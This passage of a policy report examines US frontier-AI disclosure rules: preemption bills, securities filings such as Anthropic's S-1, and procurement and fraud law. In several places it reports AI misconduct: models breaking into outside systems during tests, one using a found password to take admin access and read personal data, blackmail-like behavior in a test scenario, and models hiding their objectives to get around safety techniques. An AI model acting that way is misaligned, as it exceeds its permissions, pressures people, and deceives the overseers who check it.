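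The case therefore set no precedent for frontier safety laws, which do not regulate discrimination. But it shows that a lawsuit can help make a state back away from a law without a judgment, although Colorado's legislators had doubts about the act before anyone sued. California seems less likely to back down, because its governor and governor-elect both want a stronger law and OpenAI has asked for one too.

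No company or federal agency appears to have challenged SB 53, New York's RAISE Act or the Illinois act in court. Two of the three have yet to take effect, and a developer that sued to avoid publishing its safety plans would attract unwanted attention. The first court test may come when an attorney general seeks a penalty and the company raises the First Amendment as a defense.

### Proposals in Congress

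Congress has come closer to requiring disclosure over the past 18 months. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on most state AI regulation as part of a budget bill, with no new federal safety disclosures in exchange. The Senate voted 99–1 in July to remove the ban. An attempt to add preemption of state AI laws to the annual defense bill also failed.

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years, while leaving states free to regulate how people use AI. Your AI Reference (2026), citing Roll Call, reports the draft would have displaced AB 2013 and part of another California law, AB 1008. In return, the largest developers would have faced federal audits twice a year, according to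 Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

The audits would have added a check that SB 53 lacks, but labor unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats opposed the draft. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

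Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill on July 23, the same week OpenAI acknowledged the Hugging Face intrusion. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and shows the bill pending in committee. One of the Republican sponsors, Erin Houchin, said the intrusion was the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors," according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

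The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the state frontier laws. Much could depend on the meaning of "new." If it refers to when a state law was passed, SB 53 would remain in force, but California could not add the duties its officials recommended in November. If it covers anything beyond the federal requirements, parts of SB 53 would be blocked too. States would keep their general laws, protections for minors, rules for businesses that use AI, and control over their own purchases.

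Under the bill, a federal under secretary would receive reports assessing the largest developers' models. PolicyRisk (2026) notes that the reports and supporting material would be exempt from freedom of information requests, though the regulator would get unredacted copies. Federal officials could therefore learn more than California officials do now, but the public might learn less if the bill also overrode state requirements to publish.

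In an outline dated November 19, after the midterm elections, Trahan instead proposed "floor preemption," which would leave state laws in place if they protect people more than the federal bill does. Broadband Breakfast reports that the leading House bill is being rewritten along these lines.

| Proposal | Federal duty it would add | State duties it would displace |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | No safety disclosures | Most AI-specific rules, for ten years |
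| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Audits of the largest developers twice a year | Laws on AI development, for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Assessment reports to a federal official | Developer duties on risk transparency, audits and incidents, or at least new ones |
| Trahan's outline, November 2026 | National rules on frontier models | Only those weaker than the federal rules |

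Even with Democrats in control of Congress, any bill would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) predicts that the elections could bring a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state laws.

### One standard or several

The wish to spare companies from 50 different sets of rules is a weak argument against the three frontier laws. Supporters of a single standard make this argument, and Trump's order presents the differing rules as a problem especially for start-ups. But the frontier laws put their heavier duties only on large companies, and they are similar enough that nearly the same documents can satisfy all three.

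The argument will become stronger if the laws diverge, as they would if California alone adopted independent testing and emergency shutdowns. A federal office that received every incident report could also notice when two companies had the same problem and compare their reports with classified intelligence, both of which would be much harder for a state emergency agency.

The states can reply that Congress has had since 2025 to pass a standard and has not done so. If it had frozen state laws in the meantime, companies would not have the duties that California now enforces. The states have also left room in their laws for equivalent federal rules. In principle, they can also correct mistakes quickly. California had recommendations for amending SB 53 four months after the Hugging Face intrusion exposed the law's gaps.

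Trahan's floor would set a national minimum and let states go further. Companies could still face different rules in different states, and someone would have to decide which state laws are more protective than the federal one. A federal law might, for example, require a company to give its full test results to officials in confidence, while SB 53 requires a short public summary. Officials would learn more from the federal report and the public would learn more from the state summary, so a judge could reasonably call either law more protective.

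## What securities law makes companies tell investors

Federal securities law applies to any frontier developer that sells shares to the public, and would still apply if Congress or the courts removed every state AI law. Anthropic published its S-1, the registration document for its shares, on October 26, 2026, and began trading on November 19. Its initial public offering raised $81 billion, the most on record, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

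The public can read such a filing, unlike the incident reports that developers send to California, and investors can sue if it is false. But the federal securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), has rules to protect people who buy shares, so a company must explain the risks to the value of those shares. These only partly overlap with the risks to everyone else.

### What a listed company has to file

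An S-1 describes a company's business, accounts, owners and risks. Companies often submit a confidential draft first, as Anthropic (2026) did on June 1, and revise it after SEC staff comment. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, a company must publish the S-1 and every earlier draft at least 15 days before it starts pitching the shares to investors. The SEC later releases its staff's comment letters, normally at least 20 business days after the registration takes effect. Readers can compare Anthropic's June draft with its October filing to see how its account of the risks changed after it disclosed in July that Claude had broken into other organizations' systems.

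SEC staff check whether a filing covers the required topics, but they don't test a company's models or verify its statements about them. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard warning that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus."

A listed company files annual and quarterly reports, plus a current report within days of certain events. Three SEC rules are the most likely to make it disclose safety-relevant information.

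The rule on risk factors requires a company to describe what makes its shares risky to own. The SEC discourages warnings that would fit any company. If the section is longer than 15 pages, the company must also include a summary of no more than two pages.

The rule on legal proceedings requires companies to disclose significant lawsuits outside their routine business, including any they know a government is planning. The rule usually doesn't cover an investigation alone, so a developer can often say nothing about an attorney general's questions until a lawsuit looks likely.

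A 2023 SEC rule on cybersecurity requires listed companies to publicly report a material incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. For listed AI developers, this fills a gap in the state laws, because the rule would almost certainly cover a theft of model weights even if nobody got hurt. However, the rule covers only incidents that endanger the company's own systems or data, so it would not require a listed developer to report that its model had broken into another company's systems, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face. The SEC's list of events that require a current report also does not include failed safety tests or dangerous new abilities.

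### When a fact is material

Most of these duties apply only to material facts. Under the Supreme Court's test, a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important, given the other available information. For an event that may never happen, courts weigh both how likely it is and how much it would affect the company.

As AI developers grow, a given danger to the public becomes less likely to be material. Suppose a company worth $10 billion discovers a flaw in its model that has a 5% chance of costing it $2 billion. The expected loss is $100 million, or 1% of the company's value, and a cautious lawyer would probably disclose it. For a company worth $1 trillion, the same expected loss is 0.01% of its value, and the lawyer might leave it out. Anthropic is close to that size; Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming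 Voters* (2026) put its value at $965 billion in June.

Percentages don't settle whether an incident matters to investors, because one that costs little can still damage customers' trust, especially if the company sells itself on safety. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that any safety controversy could seriously damage its business, "regardless of fault or frequency." That warning would make it harder for the company to argue later that an incident was too minor for investors to care about.

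### False statements and lawful silence

Investors have two main ways to sue over a company's disclosures. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 applies only to the registration statement. Rule 10b-5, which the SEC adopted under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, prohibits fraud in connection with buying or selling any security.

| | Section 11 | Rule 10b-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Which statements? | The registration statement | Any statement connected with trading in the company's securities |
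| Who can sue? | Buyers who can trace their shares to the offering | Buyers and sellers whom the deception harmed; the SEC |
| Must they prove intent? | Not against the company | Yes, or recklessness |
| Is silence unlawful? | Yes, if the rules required the fact | Only if it makes another statement misleading |

Section 11 is unusually strict because it makes a company liable for any material falsehood in its registration statement when the statement took effect, even if the mistake was honest. Directors and the banks that sold the shares can escape liability by showing that they investigated with reasonable care. Investors can recover up to the price at which the company offered the shares, but the company can reduce the damages by proving that the shares fell for another reason. In theory, Anthropic could owe far more on an $81 billion offering than the $1 million maximum penalty for a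 violation of SB 53.

The Supreme Court narrowed Rule 10b-5 in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners* (2024). A Macquarie subsidiary stored high-sulfur fuel oil, and a coming international limit on sulfur in shipping fuel threatened that business. Investors argued that Macquarie should have discussed the limit in its reports, because SEC rules require companies to describe known trends that are likely to affect their results. The court unanimously held that omitting a required fact does not, by itself, violate the part of Rule 10b-5 the investors relied on. To sue over an omission under that part, investors must identify a half-truth, a statement that the missing fact makes misleading.

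An example of the difference is Alder, the hypothetical developer whose model guided novices into a water utility's controls in 12 of 40 attempts. Suppose that result is material and SEC rules require Alder to disclose it.

- If Alder leaves it out of its S-1, buyers can sue under Section 11.
- If Alder is already listed and leaves it out of a quarterly report without discussing the subject, investors have no claim under *Macquarie*, though the SEC can still bring a case for breaking its reporting rules.
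- If Alder writes in the quarterly report that its safeguards reliably prevent attacks on infrastructure, it has told a half-truth, and investors can sue if they prove that it intended to mislead them or was reckless.

A company can therefore reduce its risk of private lawsuits by saying less after it goes public. But it can't easily avoid discussing risk, and courts have found that warnings can be half-truths. In 2018 Google discovered a bug that had exposed user data on its social network. Its parent, Alphabet, told investors that its risk factors, which described such problems as something that might happen, had not materially changed. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit allowed investors to sue on the theory that a company misleads them when it presents a danger as hypothetical after it has already occurred. Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

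That ruling probably explains some of the wording in Anthropic's filing. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the company's admission that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented." Disclosing only the future risk would have exposed the company to a lawsuit.

### What private companies owe

A company that has not registered its shares generally does not have to publish annual reports, risk factors or notices of cyberattacks. But it must start reporting once a class of its shares has 2,000 holders, or 500 who are not wealthy or experienced enough to qualify as accredited investors. Employees who received shares as pay usually don't count, so a very large developer can stay private for years.

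Rule 10b-5 still applies when a private company sells shares. Its investors may negotiate for more information than any public filing contains, but they usually receive it in confidence, so outsiders depend on leaks and other companies' filings. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 reached the public through the journalist Ed Zitron, and the Financial Times verified them. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* notes that a reported contract under which Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for computing power appeared in SpaceX's filing before Anthropic had published its own. Neither disclosure included any information about safety tests.

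### Anthropic's S-1

Risk factors take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's IPO filing, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts the section at about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's IPO filing. Much of the section covers the company's dispute with the Pentagon and ordinary business problems, such as keeping staff, paying for computing power and depending on a few large customers.

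Anthropic says people inside and outside the company have raised concerns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without adequate safeguards. It adds that AI systems could act harmfully on their own and at scale because developers specified their goals badly, their aims differ from what people intended, or they try to preserve themselves. ABC News reports that Anthropic also acknowledges its most capable models have shown abilities that "could provide meaningful assistance to malicious actors" developing chemical or biological weapons.

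Anthropic's warnings about its own laboratory are more specific. Claude writes a large and growing share of the company's code and does some of its safety research. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's warning that a misaligned model, one whose goals differ from its developer's, could undermine that research or introduce weaknesses into later models. Models have also become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and Anthropic says its ability to measure how well aligned its models are "may decline as a result."

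If a company becomes less able to tell when a model is hiding something, its later disclosures become less informative, because a clean test result is weaker evidence that the model is safe, even if the company reports it honestly.

Anthropic makes few firm promises about safety in its S-1. It warns that its models' abilities could advance faster than its safeguards, and that safety measures could slow it down relative to competitors. After a close reading of the filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company will accept outside evaluators inside its offices but will not slow development unilaterally. He also thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety because it wants investors to see a fairly normal company.

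Five weeks later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The delay was unilateral, though modest compared with the industry-wide slowdown he advocates.

### Was any of it new?

Most of the facts about safety had already appeared elsewhere, often in more detail.

| Subject | In the S-1 | Already public |
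|---|---|---|
| Break-ins during tests | Four models gained unauthorized access to outside systems | Anthropic's own reports from July to September 2026 |
| Blackmail | AI models, including Anthropic's, have behaved in ways resembling blackmail | Claude Opus 4's system card (May 2025): attempts in 84% of runs of one test scenario |
| Help with weapons | The most capable models have shown abilities that could help | Stronger safeguards since May 2025, when Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 gave such help |
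| Protecting model weights | Anthropic delayed training a model by more than a month | A general account of its security controls; apparently not the delay |

In one of the four break-ins, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed settings and read someone's personal information. Investors learned this from the S-1, but they could have read about the incidents weeks earlier. On September 10, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the models had reached the open internet in four tests, all built by the same outside partner.

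The filing also lacks the scores and test descriptions that make a system card useful to researchers. By February 2026, Anthropic had published a separate report of more than 100 pages on catastrophic risks. That report is the place to start for someone who wants to know whether a Claude model is dangerous.

The training delay is the disclosure most likely to be new. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed the main stage of training a new base model while it strengthened its protections against weight theft. Radar Digital considered the delay important enough to put in the headline of *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026). The disclosure gives outsiders a rare measure of how much a safeguard slowed training. It also implies that the earlier protections were not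 good enough for the new model, which a company would not ordinarily advertise. Anthropic may have been compelled to disclose the delay, although it publicizes some delays voluntarily, as it did in November.

More importantly, the filing attached liability to statements that Anthropic could previously revise at will. Anthropic's voluntary safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), went through five new versions between February and July. The company can keep rewriting the policy, but it can't change what it told the people who bought shares in November. Section 11 doesn't require it to keep a safety practice, though. If the description of a practice was true when the registration took effect, changing the practice a year later doesn't make that description a violation.

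### SpaceX and OpenAI

SpaceX, which owns xAI, went through the same process earlier in 2026. Ortutay reports that its filing devoted 38 of more than 250 pages to risk factors. That is about 15%, compared with 28% for Anthropic's filing. SpaceX's 38 pages also had to cover risks from its rocket and satellite internet businesses, not just AI.

The difference in length shows how much discretion the rules leave companies. It doesn't prove that SpaceX was less candid, since a long section can be mostly repetition. Both companies train frontier models under the same securities laws, and neither has to publish a standard set of test results. Still, securities law required SpaceX to publish a risk section and made it liable for falsehoods there, whereas xAI could ignore the Future of Life Institute's safety survey.

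OpenAI does not appear to have made a registration statement public by early December 2026, though it could have submitted a confidential draft. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reported in September that the law firms Cooley and Wachtell were working on OpenAI's planned offering. Until the company files publicly, investors on the open market have no OpenAI risk factors to read, despite the Hugging Face intrusion and the company's other disclosed incidents.

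### What happened when mine owners had to report safety records

Even if most of Anthropic's disclosures were already public, repeating them to investors can matter. The best evidence comes from mining. In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 people. Congress responded in that year's Dodd-Frank financial reform law by requiring companies that report to the SEC to list each US mine's safety violations, proposed fines and deaths in their annual and quarterly reports. They also had to file a current report within four business days if an inspector found an imminent danger.

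The federal mine safety agency already published these records online, so Christensen, Floyd, Liu and Maffett (2017), in *The Real Effects of Mandated Dissemination of Non-Financial Information Through Financial Reports*, could study the effect of putting public information where investors would see it. They compared mines whose owners reported to the SEC with those whose owners did not, before and after the law. All the mines had the same safety regulator, so a general tightening of inspections after the explosion should have affected both groups.

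Citations for safety violations fell by about 11% more at mines covered by the law than at other mines, and injuries fell by about 13% more. Labor productivity fell by roughly 1%, which suggests the owners made real changes rather than just improving their paperwork. Mines report their own injuries, so some of the decline in injuries could reflect underreporting. Citations are harder to manipulate because government inspectors issue them.

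Repeating public safety data in financial reports may have changed companies' behavior by bringing the data to investors' attention. Few fund managers searched the mine agency's database, but they did read financial reports. The study found signs in stock prices and mutual funds' holdings that investors reacted to safety problems once these appeared in SEC filings. Executives who had to sign the reports may also have paid more attention to the numbers. The evidence that the rule had an effect is stronger than the evidence on how much each explanation contributed. Some other change that affected only listed companies could also have contributed.

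It is reasonable to expect some of this effect in AI. Many investors who would never open a system card will read an S-1, or at least a newspaper article about one. But the mining rule had three advantages that Anthropic's filing lacks:

- **Comparable numbers.** Investors could count violations at each mine and compare owners. Anthropic wrote its own descriptions of its risks.
- **An independent source.** Inspectors recorded the violations. Most information about frontier models still comes from their developers.
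- **Investors with influence.** Anthropic told buyers that its founders' special share carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and that a trust with no financial stake can elect most of the board. Ordinary shareholders can sell, but they can't outvote the founders.

A closer equivalent would be a rule requiring listed developers to report how many safety incidents they had, which outside tests found serious weaknesses, and which promised safeguards they had not yet installed. From 2028, the Illinois audits will give investors an independent account of whether large developers complied with their own frameworks. Congress could require companies to include those findings in their annual reports, as it did with mine inspections. The mine study suggests that this could change companies' behavior even if every audit were already on a company's website. But we can't infer the size of the effect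 from it, since delaying a frontier model may cost far more than fixing a ventilation fault.

### Exaggerated claims about AI

The SEC has already used the fraud rules against companies that made false claims about AI. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle charges that they had exaggerated their use of AI. Delphia had told clients that its software learned from their personal data when it did not.

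The cases continued after Trump returned to office. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of Nate, a privately held shopping company. They alleged that he raised more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases automatically, when workers in the Philippines and elsewhere did most of it by hand. As the case shows, the SEC can pursue a founder even if the company isn't listed.

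These companies overstated what their technology could do. The SEC does not appear to have brought a comparable case accusing a frontier developer of understating a danger. The same rules would apply if a developer told investors it had completed a safety test that it never ran. But that case would be harder to bring, because investigators would need to understand the tests and show that the lie mattered to investors. Exaggerated claims about a product are usually easier to expose, since someone can check whether the product works.

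### Whistleblowers and OpenAI's agreements

Employees could supply the missing evidence. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in successful cases with penalties of more than $1 million. Its Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone, including a privately held company, from using confidentiality agreements or other means to obstruct people from reporting possible securities violations to the agency. In 2023 Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, paid $225,000 to settle charges that it had made departing employees give up their right to whistleblower awards.

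In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about similar terms at OpenAI. They alleged that its agreements made employees waive their right to awards and get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal officials. They also said OpenAI's ban on disparaging the company made no exception for reports to the SEC. OpenAI replied that its policies protected employees' right to make such reports and that it had already removed disparagement clauses from its departure agreements. The SEC has announced no case over the complaint.

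The federal program covers more people than SB 53's special protections. An engineer outside the safety team, a salesperson or a contractor who tests models can report to the SEC. But the report must be about a possible securities law violation. An employee who thinks a model is dangerous has a much stronger case if the company told investors the model was safe.

Employees can influence a filing before anyone reports a violation. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher publicly resigned in protest at the risks AI companies were taking, and a colleague put the chance of human extinction from AI at more than 10%. The State of AI, a website, pointed out that if Anthropic then played down the danger in its filing to investors, one of its own senior safety researchers would be publicly contradicting it. In the S-1, Anthropic acknowledges concerns "within our organization." It might have included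 those words anyway, but leaving them out would have been risky.

### Lighter rules and private arbitration

The SEC has been moving toward less disclosure. President Trump called in September 2025 for companies to report every six months instead of every quarter, and SEC Chair Paul Atkins supported the idea. In January 2026 Atkins asked for comments on a broad revision of the rules on what companies disclose outside their financial statements. Banking associations had already asked the agency to repeal the four-day rule on cybersecurity incidents, the disclosure rule most likely to reveal a theft of model weights.

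If a revision shortened filings by cutting generic warnings but kept the specific facts, investors might notice those facts more easily. Less frequent reports would do more damage in AI, where a developer can train, test and release a model between two six-monthly reports.

A change in how shareholders sue could matter even more. On September 17, 2025, the SEC announced that it would no longer delay a company's registration because the company plans to send investors' claims to arbitration. Arbitration is private, usually with no public hearing and little published reasoning. If a company also bars investors from joining their claims, few will find it worthwhile to bring one. Section 11 would remain law, but a company that hid a dangerous incident would be less likely to face a public lawsuit over it.

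Anthropic is a Delaware company, and a 2025 amendment to Delaware's corporate law appears to prevent companies from keeping such claims out of court. Other states may be more permissive, so a developer that wants arbitration could incorporate in one of them if its investors accept the terms.

### Are risk factors written for anyone but investors?

Critics have some reason to call risk factors boilerplate. A warning is easy to add and may help a company defeat a lawsuit, so its lawyers include every danger they can think of. An alarming sentence therefore isn't necessarily an admission. Bloomberg notes that critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing," which means making its products sound impressive by calling them dangerous. Mowshowitz considers most S-1s repetitive boilerplate but found passages in Anthropic's that deserved close attention.

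Research on other companies supports reading the changes closely. *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2020) compared the wording of companies' reports from year to year and found that companies that made large changes tended to have worse stock returns afterward. This suggests that the changes contained bad news and that most investors were slow to notice it. Anthropic's first annual report, due in 2027, will allow the same comparison. If "could happen" becomes "has happened" in a warning, readers will learn of an incident even if the surrounding pages are the same.

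Candor can also hurt the company. Anthropic says in the S-1 that regulators have used its disclosures to justify closer scrutiny and could impose stricter rules on it than on less open competitors. It also warns that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation." Securities law reduces this disadvantage relative to listed competitors, which have the same duties, but not relative to private ones.

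The objection that risk factors serve investors rather than the public is harder to answer. Chakravorti (2026) argues in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* that the prospectus describes harms only as possible costs to Anthropic. He found one passing mention of people relying too heavily on AI and none of workers losing skills, although both could affect many people who own no shares.

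A catastrophe can cost the world far more than it costs a company's shareholders, who can't lose more than their shares are worth. A 1-in-1,000 chance of a disaster that would cost the world $10 trillion has an expected cost of $10 billion. If the developer is worth $965 billion, its shareholders' expected loss is at most about $1 billion, and less if courts never hold the company responsible. Materiality depends on the shareholders' loss. The risk may still be important enough to disclose, but securities law doesn't require the company to estimate the other $9 billion.

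Chakravorti proposes that Anthropic publish a separate "Public Risk Statement" about how its products could harm other people. Delaware law already requires something similar. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people its conduct affects, and periodically report to shareholders on how it has served those people. Chakravorti says its reports so far have described effort rather than results. Delaware lets a company choose the standards for measuring its own progress, so Anthropic could decide whether to report the number of people harmed by its models.

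## What government buyers can require

A government that has stopped regulating AI developers still buys from them, and as a customer it can ask for information that regulators have no power to demand. States can also ask for this information when they buy AI, and neither President Trump's December 2025 order nor the FRONTIER Act would take that power away.

### From a tender to a fraud case

An agency that wants safety-relevant information asks for it in its call for bids, either as a document or as a signed statement called an attestation. The winning vendor supplies it, and the contract makes the requirement a condition of payment. If the vendor then bills the agency knowing that the statement was false, the bill may be a false claim under the federal False Claims Act.

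The vendor can owe three times what the government lost, plus roughly $14,000 to $28,000 for each false claim. Recklessness is enough for liability. Someone who knows about the fraud, usually an employee, can sue on the government's behalf and keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered.

Suppose Alder, the hypothetical developer, sells its model to a federal agency for $4 million. The contract requires a summary of Alder's cyber tests, and Alder writes that no novice got into an industrial control system, when in fact 12 of 40 attempts succeeded. If a court finds that the product was worthless to the agency, Alder owes $12 million plus penalties. The $12 million alone is 12 times the maximum penalty for a violation of SB 53. An engineer who reported the lie receives between $1.8 million and $3 million of the damages if the Justice Department takes over the case, and up to $3.6 million if it doesn't.

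The falsehood must also matter to the government's decision to pay. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that calling a requirement a condition of payment does not by itself prove that it matters. If an agency keeps paying after it learns the truth, that is strong evidence that the requirement was unimportant. An agency that collects safety documents and ignores what they reveal therefore weakens any later fraud case.

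### What federal agencies ask for now

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets purchasing policy for most federal agencies. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, issued in April 2025, covers contracts agencies put out to bid on or after September 30, 2025. Agencies must test AI systems before buying them, as far as practicable, and contracts must let them continue testing afterward. An agency that runs its own tests must use data the vendor cannot see. If the vendor runs the tests, the agency must, where practicable, ask for results detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce.

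This is more than SB 53 requires, since that law requires only summaries. But the tests check whether a product suits the agency's purpose. An agency buying a chatbot to answer tax questions would check whether its answers are right, and would have little reason to find out whether the underlying model can help someone make a pathogen. The memo also exempts intelligence agencies and national security systems, where officials might have more reason to find out.

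Contracts must not prevent an agency from sharing a vendor's test methods and results internally, but the memo does not require agencies to publish them. Under a companion memo, according to the National Law Review, agencies must publish yearly inventories of how they use AI, along with certain risk determinations and waivers. The public can therefore learn how an agency uses a model without learning what the developer told the agency.

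On December 11, 2025, the day Trump ordered officials to challenge state AI laws, OMB issued guidance on buying language models. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) carries out an earlier order against "woke AI," which requires the models that agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Agencies must ask vendors for four things:

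- the policy on acceptable uses of the model;
- a model, system or data card;
- guides or other resources for users;
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the two principles.

OMB notes that system cards often describe risks, safeguards and test scores, but it does not require any of these. Most frontier developers already publish system cards, so an agency may receive a document that anyone can download.

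Agencies can ask for more, but OMB wants the extra questions to focus on truthfulness and neutrality. These questions cover bias test results, the kinds of output that safety filters block, and any changes a developer made to comply with another government's rules, which would include those of California and the European Union. OMB's list mentions red-teaming only as a way to find bias. Hickok (2026) criticizes the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

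One part of the guidance could help with safety. OMB tells agencies to identify the relevant documentation requirements as material to payment, so that they can more easily end a contract with a vendor that won't correct violations of the principles. The same wording could also support a fraud case over a system card that misreported a safety test. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

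### The General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other agencies can use, so its standard terms reach many vendors. Its March 2026 draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, would have made vendors provide system cards, known limitations and performance figures on request. The government would have had to keep confidential answers secret unless a law required their release.

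Industry objected to much of the draft. A revised version in June exempted trade secrets from the documentation duties, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The revision still applied to companies outside the main contract, including model developers, as Letson, Fuentes and Delmare pointed out in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (2026). Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir were among the companies that still had serious objections in August, including to the possible exclusion of open-source AI, according to Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026).

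The final clause took effect on October 19, 2026, though contracting officers could use it sooner and can add it to existing contracts. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, describes three provisions related to safety. A vendor must notify the government within seven days of a material change that weakens a model's safety guardrails. The government can run its own automated tests, including tests for safety, and can suspend use of a model at any time.

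The seven-day notice is the most useful of these for learning about frontier models. SB 53's slower 30-day rule covers changes to a company's safety framework, but not the weakening of a filter on a model already in use. However, the seven-day notice goes to the government, and the clause leaves room for dispute over which changes are material.

Vendors must also report material violations of the clause within 72 hours, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). Most of the clause is about protecting government data, so a developer would not ordinarily have to report that its model had escaped from a test.

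### California and other state buyers

California began asking vendors about generative AI before it regulated frontier developers. Governor Newsom ordered new purchasing guidelines in 2023, and the state published them in March 2024. Bidders must disclose whether their products include generative AI and complete a fact sheet about it. The purchasing agency must assess the risks before it signs a contract. The questions mostly concern how the product would work in a state office, including errors, bias and privacy, so a vendor can answer them without describing tests for catastrophic risk.

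In March 2026 Newsom told officials to recommend new certifications in which AI vendors would explain how they prevent illegal content, harmful bias and violations of civil rights. These subjects matter to the people a state agency serves, but they overlap little with the risks SB 53 covers.

The fact sheets go to the buyer, but members of the public can request them under California's public records law, though the state can withhold trade secrets. California also has its own False Claims Act, which lets insiders sue over false statements to state and local agencies.

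Other governments publish more about what they buy. A 2023 Connecticut law requires a public inventory of the AI systems its state agencies use. San José publishes a register of its algorithms, with information about their training data and performance. A government buying a frontier model could likewise publish the vendor's safety tests, if it asked for them and the contract allowed it.

### What happened to the secure-software attestations

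The U.S. government has already tried using its purchases to find out how companies manage a technical risk. In 2020, officials discovered that hackers had inserted malicious code into an update of SolarWinds software, which many federal agencies used. President Biden responded in May 2021 with Executive Order 14028, and in 2022 the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to use only software whose makers attested to secure development practices.

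The form, which the government's cybersecurity agency released in March 2024, covered four subjects. A company had to declare that it:

- built its software in a secure environment, with measures such as multifactor authentication;
- made a good-faith effort to keep its source code supply chain trustworthy;
- kept records of where the components of its code came from;
- checked for vulnerabilities, including with automated tools, and had a process for dealing with those it found.

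The chief executive or an authorized employee had to sign the form. It did not require security test results or a list of known flaws.

A company that could not attest to a practice could explain the gap to the agency and submit a plan to fix it. OMB told agencies to keep these explanations from being published. That protected software from attackers, but it also made the most revealing answers the least likely to reach the public. The attestations stayed with the government unless a vendor published its completed form.

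Days before leaving office in January 2025, Biden tried to strengthen the system by requiring vendors to submit evidence for their claims. The government would have checked the evidence and published the results with the companies' names. Trump removed those provisions in June 2025, before any results were published. In January 2026, OMB withdrew the general requirement and let each agency decide whether to ask for an attestation.

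The episode is a warning for anyone who hopes to learn about AI risks this way. The government took almost three years after Biden's order to produce a form, then made it optional less than two years later. Companies may have improved their practices before signing, but no one can tell from the public record whether they did.

### How false security claims came to light

False Claims Act settlements have revealed more than the attestations did. The settlements concern older security requirements in government contracts, and each of the cases below began with a whistleblower.

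| Company | Settlement | What the government or whistleblower alleged |
|---|---|---|
| Aerojet Rocketdyne, 2022 | $9 million | The rocket maker misrepresented its compliance with cybersecurity rules in contracts with the Pentagon and NASA |
| MORSECORP, 2025 | $4.6 million | The defense contractor reported a security score of 104 out of 110 and did not promptly correct it after a consultant arrived at −142 |
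| Illumina, 2025 | $9.8 million | The company sold gene-sequencing machines with software vulnerabilities and falsely said the software met security standards |

Illumina denied the allegations, and its settlement was not a finding of liability. Still, the case concerned weaknesses in a product, so a fraud suit over an AI model might look similar. The government argued that Illumina's claims for payment were false whether or not anyone had broken into a machine. By the same reasoning, a developer that lied to an agency about a safeguard could be liable even if the model had not hurt anyone.

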